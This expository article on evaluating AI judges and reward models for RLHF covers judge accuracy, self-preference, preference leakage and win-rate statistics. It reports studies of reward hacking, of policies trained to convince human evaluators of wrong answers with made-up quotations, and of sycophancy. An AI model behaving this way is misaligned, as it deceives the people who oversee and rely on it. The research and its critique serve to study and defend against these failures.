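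Wen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Razin and colleagues on one point. When Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy on responses from the model they went on to train, the correlation rose only slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The conflict probably comes from how the reward models differed in each study. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed in the amount of random label noise, which should make a reward model worse on all models' responses alike. Razin and colleagues' reward models had learned from different responses, so a reward model could be good on one kind and poor on another. An AI judge that wasn't built for the policy being trained is more like Razin and colleagues' reward models.

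*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. Reward variance is one possible reason, because a more accurate reward model can still give a policy's typical responses more similar scores.

Both studies used models in place of human evaluators. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes. They trained policies with several reward models and released the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between responses from two anonymous models. They then compared the votes with the reward models' scores on RewardBench, the standard test of reward-model accuracy at the time. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies.

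Part of the trouble may be that developers had tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) see a sign of this in their data for *RewardBench 2*, a successor that uses mostly unpublished prompts. Scores on the two tests matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself.

Average accuracy can also hide a weakness on one kind of task. Frick and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same language model. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward picked the correct answer 61% of the time on average over five subjects, but only 49% of the time for computer programs. internLM2-7B-Reward averaged 60% but picked the correct program only 44% of the time, so a developer training a coding assistant would get more accurate labels by choosing at random.

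### Similar policies from unequal reward models

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several correct answers. On most of them, the reward model must score the one good response above the other three, so random guessing gets 25%. To test whether these scores predict a trained model's quality, Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO against each of 17 reward models, then averaged each trained model's results on nine benchmarks.

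Reward models with low accuracy on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies than the rest, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of similar quality. These policies were about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy.

The researchers reported the best checkpoint across several settings for each reward model. This can hide damage from overoptimization, as it can in Lee and colleagues' study. The nine benchmarks may also miss differences in tone or flattery.

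A mismatch between the reward model and the policy hurt results much more than a low RewardBench 2 score did. Some of the reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 but went through different post-training. Several of these had top scores on RewardBench 2 but often failed to improve the policy at all, and changing the KL penalty did not help. Policies also did much worse when the reward model and PPO were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own policy and prompts instead of using the finished reward model.

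This advice is harder to follow when an AI judge scores responses directly during training, because the judge will almost always come from a different lineage than the policy. The judge's labels can instead train a reward model that starts from the policy's own checkpoint, as in the usual pipeline, which should avoid the mismatch. RewardBench 2 doesn't show whether the same problem affects judges that score directly, since all 17 reward models in the PPO experiment were trained on preference pairs.

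### The same judge under different instructions

The format in which developers ask for a judgment can change both its accuracy and its usefulness for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-ended questions in medicine and science in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

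In the reference protocol, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writing a short critique and then answering true or false. Each variant changed one feature of this protocol: it used a rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, put the verdict before the critique, omitted the critique, or put all the criteria in a single request. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, and the policies were two Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters.

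Zhang and colleagues trained the policies with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of responses to each question, here eight, and compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from that question. They therefore measured the *tie rate*, the share of response pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the *uniformity rate*, the share of groups in which all rewards are equal (zero sample variance). If six of the eight responses score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied (54%), but the group is not uniform.

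A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the policies on two sets of test questions in each field. The table shows its average scores, out of 100, over the two policies and the two test sets. The tie rates are averages over the two policies.

| Judge | Protocol | Tie rate, medicine / science | Policy score, medicine / science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reference | 37% / 29% | 24.5 / 43.7 |
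| Qwen2.5-3B | Rating from 0 to 10 | lower than reference | 24.0 / 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verdict, then critique | 45% / 34% | 25.3 / 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verdict only | 42% / 37% | 24.6 / 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All criteria at once | 40% / 60% | 23.8 / 42.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reference | 33% / 31% | 25.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Rating from 0 to 10 | lower than reference | 26.1 / 46.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Verdict, then critique | 33% / 29% | 25.7 / 44.8 |
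| GPT-OSS-20B | Verdict only | 50% / 33% | 25.7 / 44.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | All criteria at once | 34% / 34% | 25.1 / 44.5 |

Most of these differences are small. Repeated runs of the same set-up typically varied by about half a point to one point, and sometimes by much more, so the number of comparisons that agree in direction is more informative than any single difference.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. They used responses that the policies had written during training, so if accuracy fails to predict the results, outdated test data can't be the reason.

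The ordering by label accuracy and the ordering by policy quality differ most clearly for ratings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations of policy and field, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four combinations but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of ratings to their finer detail. If one response partly meets a criterion and another ignores it, a strict judge marks both as false, while a rating can distinguish them.

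However, the study's most striking divergence depends on comparing two accuracy figures that are calculated differently. A true-or-false verdict either matches the majority or doesn't, while a rating gets partial credit based on its distance from the three models' average score. A rating one point away counts as 90% accurate.

Where the definition stayed the same, the judge's accuracy was a better predictor of the policy's quality. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate of the three critique formats in five of eight combinations and produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. Asking about all the criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight combinations and produced the worse policy in 10 of 16 comparisons.

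The judge's tie rate did not reliably predict the trained policy's quality. With the smaller judge, putting the verdict first raised the tie rate for both policies in both fields, but improved the policy in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can mislead its verdict, so some of the distinctions the smaller judge drew after writing a critique may have been wrong. In the most extreme case, when GPT-OSS-20B judged the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's medical answers without writing critiques, the tie rate rose from 35% to 69% and the uniformity rate rose from 6% to 39%, but the policy's test scores changed by at most 0.2 points.

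The results held only partly for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Ratings and verdict-first judgments each beat the reference in three of four comparisons, while asking about all the criteria at once beat it in two.

### Best-of-n selection as a cheaper test

The most direct test of candidate judges is to train a policy with each one, but this takes a lot of compute. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the result also depends on the choice of algorithm, network and settings, so a bad policy doesn't always mean a bad reward model.

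Best-of-n selection tests a judge without training a model on its feedback. An evaluator compares the responses the judge picks with ordinary responses from the starting policy, and can reuse the same samples for every judge. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on one set of 16 responses per prompt, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on RewardBench 2.

Best-of-n selection also applies a known amount of optimization pressure. It moves the policy by at most about log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.6 for n = 4 and 1.8 for n = 16. A developer can look for overoptimization by increasing n. Frick and colleagues did this up to n = 32 on questions with checkable answers, and found that many reward models chose worse programs as n grew. Zhang and colleagues found no such decline with their judges. Selection beat a single response in all 32 of their tests, by 7.8 points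 on average with n = 4 and by 17.2 with n = 40. The judge in these tests saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 0 to 100, so the tests don't directly check the protocols used for training.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so its results can't show whether a reward model's scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, however close its scores are. In the earlier example, picking the higher-scoring of two answers gives an average quality of 0.72 with reward model A and 0.61 with B, although B would train the policy 25 times as fast.

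Best-of-n testing also seems to miss the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. Best-of-16 results kept rising with RewardBench 2 scores, but PPO failed with some of the highest-scoring reward models. The other benchmarks they checked also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly. In best-of-n, a judge can choose only among responses that the starting policy already writes, so the test gives little evidence about behaviour that appears only after long training. A judge still needs a trial run after passing best-of-n, though it is probably not worth training on if it fails.

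### Measurements besides agreement

Developers should measure agreement on the prompts they will train on, as well as on the policy's own responses, because the choice of prompts can matter a great deal. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the rank correlation with results in mathematics was 0.61 for accuracy on mathematics prompts and at most 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted almost nothing (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others. They also found that ranking five responses per prompt predicted policy quality slightly better than comparing two, but with a fixed budget for human comparisons, the extra responses brought no clear benefit for PPO.

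A developer can measure ties without human labels by sampling eight responses per prompt and counting how often the judge gives them all the same score. A very high rate means wasted computation, but a low rate says little about the judge's quality, since a judge that added a random decimal to every score would have no ties. Having the judge score the same responses several times shows which of its distinctions are stable, though a stable distinction can still be biased.

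Measuring the direction of a judge's errors requires no more human labels than measuring its agreement rate. Suppose that raters prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs and the judge disagrees with them on 22%. If the disagreements were random, the judge would prefer the longer response in 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.22, or about 56% of pairs. A judge with the same agreement rate that prefers the longer response in 70% of pairs has a systematic bias toward length. With 1,000 pairs, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The same comparison works for flattery, refusals or any other feature that a developer can detect, but it can't reveal biases that the judge and the raters share.

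When a judge checks criteria, developers can count its wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. When Zhang and colleagues had the smaller judge check all the criteria at once, it approved more of them overall, and the increase was largest for criteria early and in the middle of the list. Training on those verdicts puts less pressure on a policy to meet these criteria, because the judge tends to approve them anyway.

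A judge's written reasoning can help developers find biases they hadn't thought to measure. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, note that developers mostly train judges to reach the right verdict, without separately rewarding them for choosing the right criteria. On subjective tasks, the choice of criteria can decide the verdict. In one of their examples, the judge set out to assess a story for originality, while the human rater cared about details that a reader could verify. Training judges on the raters' written reasons as well as their verdicts gave accuracy 2 to 9 points higher on subjective tasks than training on verdicts alone. They tested the judges' verdicts, not policies trained on them, but a developer could use the same kind of data to check a judge for biases, by comparing its reasons with the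 rater's on pairs where they disagree.

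## Who judges the trained model

The evaluator that determines a win rate can make the same mistakes as the judge that supplied the training labels. When it does, training on those mistakes raises the win rate, so the model appears to improve by learning them.

### One model as judge and evaluator

The earlier example of two judges shows how large this effect can be. Judge A made only random mistakes, while judge B ranked responses by q + 0.5f, where q is quality and f is an irrelevant feature. With β at 0.5, the two policies are equal in quality, but the average f of judge B's policy is one point higher. If judge B is also the evaluator, its scores for the two policies' responses differ by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √2.5, or 1.58. The policy trained on its labels then wins

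$$\Phi\Big(\frac{0.5}{1.58}\Big) = 62\%$$

of comparisons, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β at 0.25, it wins 74%, although 16% of its responses are now harmful. Testing on more prompts would make the 62% more precise without bringing it any closer to 50%.

Random mistakes by the evaluator instead pull every win rate towards 50%. If an evaluator reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random, a true win rate of 70% appears as 60%.

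Sharma and colleagues' comparison was circular in this way. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using human evaluators, and Banerjee and colleagues avoided it by using a judge and an evaluator from different developers.

Models may also favour text they wrote themselves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then compare their own summaries with those by the other models and by people. When any two of these models compared their summaries with each other's, their average confidence levels in their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If neither model favoured its own text, the two figures would add up to 100%, as 60% and 40% do.

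GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by people and other models 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the other two models' accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognized its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. When they attached false source labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries labelled as their own on one dataset, but showed no clear change on the other.

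A model's preference for its own answer isn't a mistake if that answer is better. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), much of the self-preference in capable models is legitimate in this sense. Stronger models gave wrong answers less often, but when they did, they were more biased towards those answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another explanation. A model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, no matter who wrote them. They took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

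$$P(\text{vote for own worse answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's worse answer}).$$

Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained after this correction. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Self-preference after correction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 |
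| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 46.8% | −22.2 |

On the task that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for a worse summary when it was their own than when another model had written it. These two results come from only 59 and 114 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. Roytburg and colleagues relied on models instead of people for the correct verdicts on all the open-ended tasks. Several of the larger models still clearly preferred their own answers.

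The correction matters less to a developer who only wants a reliable win rate. A judge that gives the worse answer nearly a 50% chance of winning, regardless of its source, is close to guessing on those questions and will make real differences between policies harder to detect.

### Judges and the models that learned from them

A policy under test is usually a different model from the evaluator, but it may have learned from the evaluator's labels or responses. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this inflates the policy's results. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs.

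Their leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the one it gets from the other student's teacher:

$$\text{score} = \text{average over both students of } \frac{W_{\text{own}} - \overline{W}}{\overline{W}}, \qquad \overline{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

The score is relative, so it doesn't directly give a difference in win rates. If two students are equally good when both evaluators' results are averaged, a score of 23.6% means each student wins 61.8% of the time when its own teacher evaluates and 38.2% when the other student's teacher does.

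The following scores are for students based on Mistral 7B, averaged over two benchmarks. The evaluators were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, or related models.

| Evaluator's relation to the source of the training data | How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | SFT on its responses | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the evaluator | SFT on the source's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
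| Same series of models | SFT on the source's responses | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | SFT on the source's responses | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on its preference labels | 5.2% |
| Same model | Examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

DPO on preference labels is the closest case to RLAIF. The starting model had learned from human-written examples, and the two judges only labelled pairs of its responses. If the two students are equally good, a score of 5.2% means that a student has a win rate of 52.6% with its own judge. The benchmarks have 500 and 805 questions, so chance could account for much of the difference from 50%.

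Training on the evaluator's labels therefore seems to inflate a win rate much less than training on its responses does, at least for one DPO run on a small model. In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, this difference may have helped the SFT policies, which were trained on responses the evaluator had written. The inflation from labels should grow with stronger optimization, as in the example of judge B.

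A low leakage score doesn't prove that two evaluators are unbiased. The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (−0.1% and 1.7% for the two kinds of student), but between 16% and 28% when Gemini was one of the pair. The score reveals a bias only if the two evaluators disagree, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have similar preferences. An evaluator from another company is therefore not necessarily independent.

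The evaluators' bias toward their own students doesn't seem to come from recognizing them. When Li and colleagues prompted the three teachers to identify their students' responses, they did no better than about chance. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified the source of 82.4% of responses, so the students' writing carried traces of their teachers. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, and weakest in mathematics.

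### When people are the evaluators

Using human evaluators avoids the circularity of AI judging models trained on AI feedback, but a similar problem can arise when models are trained on human preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people that it is. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

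The researchers trained the question-answering policy with two reward models, one trained on human judgments of answers and arguments from this task and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. People then evaluated answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training.

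| Task and reward | Change in human approval, in points | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After training, made-up quotations and statistics convinced evaluators more often, and wrong programs more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Rewarding correctness directly improved it, and wrong answers then misled people far less often.

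Later work casts doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the question-answering policy was given only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check the answer. In their reproduction, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

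Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving full stories to both models, switching to Llama 3.1 and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had produced no improvement. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but they don't think this milder truncation explains most of that task's result.

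Wen, Zhong and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic in a reply included in the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that many developers shorten inputs to save computation, and that people with limited time can't check long documents either. The disagreement is partly about what counts as ordinary training. The original experiment shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to find the right answer. The rerun suggests that when both have it, answering correctly can be the easier way to earn reward.

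Even before RLHF, evaluators with the passage in front of them made errors on more than 40% of the questions, so this result doesn't depend on how the researchers trained the policies. That is not much better than the 50% error rate expected from guessing between two answers. A win rate collected under these conditions would mostly measure how convincing the responses are.

Other evidence also shows that approval can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%, while vague wording and unverified claims became more common. People can also be inconsistent about what they like. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses data in which identical content received ratings across the whole scale.

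### What a win rate can miss

Even with perfect evaluators, a win rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample. For n independent comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

or 4.4 percentage points either way when n is 500. A measured win rate of 52% is then compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 47.6% to 56.4%. If the true rate were 54%, a test of this size would fail to find a significant difference more than half the time. "Not significantly different from 50%" is therefore weak evidence that two policies are equally good.

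To support a claim of equality, developers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then check that the whole margin of error falls within it. If they can accept a difference of up to five points from 50%, 500 comparisons are enough only when the measured rate is between 49.4% and 50.6%. With 2,400 comparisons, the margin of error shrinks to two points, and any measured rate between 47% and 53% would support the claim.

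The margin also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If five people judge the same 100 pairs, their 500 verdicts contain less information than verdicts on 500 different pairs. If two people's verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4, the margin is 7.1 points instead of 4.4.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 independent responses is (1 − p)^2000. This is 5% when p is about 0.15%, so a test with no failures can only rule out failure rates above about 0.15% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service giving a million responses a day would fail about 1,500 times daily. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 responses without a failure.

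A win rate is a poor measure of rare, serious failures, even in a very large sample. Suppose a new policy wins 55% of comparisons, except that one response in 1,000 contains dangerous medical advice and always loses. This lowers the win rate by about 0.05 points, and measuring a change that small would take more than three million comparisons. A win rate also counts a response with dangerous advice as a single loss, the same as a response that loses because of a clumsy sentence.

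The two-judge example shows the same problem with more common failures. With β at 0.25, evaluators who recognized every harmful response would still prefer judge B's policy in about 42% of comparisons. This win rate understates the difference in average value, which is 0.8 for judge B's policy and 4.0 for judge A's.

### Better evaluation designs

The simplest improvement is to use different models for training and evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) did this for models that rank search results, using one judge to supply the training scores and a second to evaluate the trained models. The second judge scored a large ranking model trained on the first judge's scores much lower than a simpler model trained to imitate it. The paper suggests that the larger model had picked up the first judge's quirks, which an evaluation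 by that judge alone would have rewarded.

Developers can learn more by having both the training judge and an independent model evaluate the same responses. If the training judge gives the new policy a win rate of 62% and the independent evaluator gives it 50%, the policy may have learned the judge's errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a fuller version of this design that varies the origin of the evaluator, and cites findings that evaluators favour models that behave similarly to them. Checking a new evaluator against human judgments is still worthwhile, since two models may share a bias.

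Expert or ground-truth checks can catch errors that all the models share. Developers can run programs against thorough tests and look up citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this laborious step. Experts also need enough time and the relevant documents, or they will have the same difficulty as the evaluators who had three minutes per passage.

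A small number of expert verdicts can correct a large number of verdicts from a model. Suppose a model gives a policy a win rate of 58% on 5,000 prompts. On a random 400 of these, the model's win rate is 59% and the experts' is 52%. Subtracting the seven-point difference from 58% gives a corrected win rate of 51%. If the model and the experts disagree on only 10% of pairs, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about three points, compared with about five for the 400 expert verdicts alone. If they disagree on 30%, the corrected rate is less precise than the expert verdicts alone, so this simple correction helps only when the model is already a fairly good judge.

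Length control removes one known bias but doesn't make an evaluator independent. Li and colleagues found a leakage score of 18.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2, which already corrects for length. In a test with a newer Gemini model as judge, having another model rewrite the responses to remove their distinctive style reduced the score for the same pair of teachers from 17.5% to 9.0%. Corrections for length or style can also remove real quality, for example if the longer response was better because it included a necessary warning.

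Changing the evaluator's instructions seems to help less. In a separate test on pairs that people had judged, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a response from one of its students than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 when they changed the prompt to reduce the bias, and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before choosing. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3.

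When a judge is known to favour certain features, targeted tests are more informative than a general win rate. If the judge favours flattery, a developer can count flattering responses before and after training, and can write prompts in which flattery does harm, such as a user asking for approval of a dangerous plan. If a failure occurs in 0.1% of ordinary responses but 10% of responses to these prompts, 200 of them will produce about 20 failures, while 200 ordinary prompts would probably produce none. The test can show whether training made the problem worse, though not how often the failure occurs in everyday use. OpenAI did not run such a test for flattery before the GPT-4o update.

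These tests should be repeated at several points in training, because a policy that passes early may fail after more optimization. If the training judge's scores keep rising while an independent evaluator's level off, further training is probably exploiting the judge. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint from such a series also biases its score upward. Among ten equally good checkpoints, each tested on a separate set of 500 comparisons, the highest-scoring one will appear about 3.4 points better than it is, so the chosen policy needs a final test on new prompts.

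Evaluators need checking too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends randomizing the order of items and asking people to rate some of them twice. When the evaluator is a model, its judgments need to be averaged over both orders of each pair, as Lee and colleagues did for their judges. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

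## What agreement can show about whether human values have been specified

People sometimes take a high agreement rate as evidence for a larger claim: that the judge's criterion captures human values well enough to train a model on. That claim is about specification adequacy, and getting to it from an agreement rate takes three premises:

1. The judge picks the same responses as human raters on pairs where the choice depends on values, such as honesty or the risk of harm.
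2. If it does, the criterion behind its choices is close to theirs.
3. Training a policy on a criterion close to theirs produces behaviour that they would endorse.

An agreement rate is direct evidence for the first premise if judging the pairs requires a grasp of values. If one response in most pairs is garbled, a judge can match the raters 90% of the time without understanding values at all. The rate also depends on the judge's instructions. Lee and colleagues tried ten combinations of instructions and worked examples for harmlessness, and agreement ranged from 69.2% to 72.1%.

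The second premise is harder to support because many criteria would lead to the same choices on a limited set of pairs. If the honest response is usually the more pleasing one, a judge that rewards pleasing answers will look like one that rewards honesty. Only pairs in which the honest answer is less pleasing can distinguish these judges. A developer who wants evidence for this premise should collect such pairs and check whether the judge's disagreements tend to favor one kind of answer.

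The third premise concerns responses that training has made common, so the best evidence for it comes from trained policies and from evaluators with enough time and information. Perfect label agreement wouldn't guarantee that the premise holds. Dubois and colleagues found that even a policy trained on crowdworkers' own labels got worse by crowdworkers' standards after too much training.

### The optimistic case

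Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes an optimistic case about language models in general. Barnett was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long argued that it will be very hard to make advanced AI safe.

He separates two problems. One is to specify a function that ranks outcomes roughly as ordinary people would. The other is to get an AI system to care about maximizing that function. He argues that MIRI's researchers expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 was already on the way to solving the first.

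One of Barnett's examples is a story by Yudkowsky in which someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. A device that granted the wish literally might throw her out of the building. GPT-4 usually does what the user meant, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. In Barnett's words, it can "transparently pinpoint to us which outcomes are good and which outcomes are bad". He stresses that people can get these judgments by asking, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing.

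A preference judge is a small working version of this idea. Barnett counts a solution as adequate if it is "about as good as humans", so agreement with human raters seems a natural test.

Looking back a year later, Barnett put more weight on behaviour. He recalls that around 2015 many people expected an AI system to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This bears on the third premise as well as the first. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on preference labels that were surely imperfect, yet the model still mostly did what people wanted. But this behaviour was observed in ordinary use after a moderate amount of training, so it is weaker evidence about a policy trained much harder against the same labels.

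### Judging well and staying reliable under optimization

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble with a task like "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thinks the hard part is shaping what a system prefers, and that complex values make this harder because there is more to get right. Barnett answered that he had drawn the same distinction and had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

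This distinction is concrete in AI feedback, because the judge's knowledge affects the policy only through labels and usually a reward model. Stephen McAleese, another commenter, doubts that there is a clear line between a model's predictions and its preferences. He notes that a reward model starts out as a language model, so it should contain all of the language model's knowledge. But its scores may use very little of that knowledge. Singhal and colleagues' reward models relied heavily on length, although they started from language models that could represent much more.

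Another comment in the same thread is about which of the goals that fit a system's training is simplest for it to adopt, given its existing knowledge. If a model can represent "honest" and "looks honest to a hurried rater" equally easily, labels that fit both do not favor learning the first. Both goals may also be easier to represent for a model with more knowledge.

Bensinger asked how skill with language would help anyone control a superintelligence. He thinks the main problem is aiming such a system at any goal at all, and that choosing the right goal is a smaller step after that. Barnett accepted another reader's summary of his view, that a program can now refer to human values in a few lines of code that ask GPT what is good. Someone objected that a few lines of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would lack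 context and be too slow to consult on every decision.

A judge that can answer millions of questions is far more useful for training than a stranger on the phone, and AI feedback depends on that advantage. But training on millions of the judge's answers also gives a model many chances to learn responses that the judge overrates.

Vojta Kovarik's comment comes closest to the third premise. Kovarik grants that current language models care about people's preferences, but asks whether powerful systems would do so *robustly*. They would need to have no competing goals, generalize correctly instead of just maximizing approval, and not break down under much stronger optimization. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

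Barnett defines the problem as matching human values "with high fidelity", and treats this as equivalent to "specifying a utility function that can be optimized safely". But the first requirement can be met without the second, and an agreement rate tests only the first. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the labels matched the true standard perfectly, yet training against reward models fitted to them eventually lowered quality by that standard.

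Barnett considers it unreasonable to require better than human-level judgment, and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays, which he reads as requiring only the judgments a person would actually make. He may be right about the essays, but how good a judge needs to be depends on how hard developers train against it. Human-level judgment may be good enough to answer a question or guide light training, but too unreliable to withstand a long search for responses that exploit it.

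### When one missing value is enough

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) explains why a criterion might be nearly right and still lead to a terrible outcome. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it spends eternity replaying one highly optimized experience. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third values everything except conscious experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. But he adds that "not every single blow will shatter all value".

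Each of these minds lacks one value entirely and optimizes the rest without limit. A trained judge could similarly lack a value such as boredom. A judge that compares two responses can't detect that the policy has started giving every user the same advice. Raters who see the same two responses can't either, so their agreement is no evidence about values that only show up across many responses.

Whether the omission does any damage depends on how the missing value is related to what the judge rewards. Suppose that each response has a helpfulness u and an honesty v, both normally distributed among the SFT model's responses with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores only u. If u and v have a correlation of ρ, the optimal policy has averages of

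$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v] = \frac{\rho}{\beta}.$$

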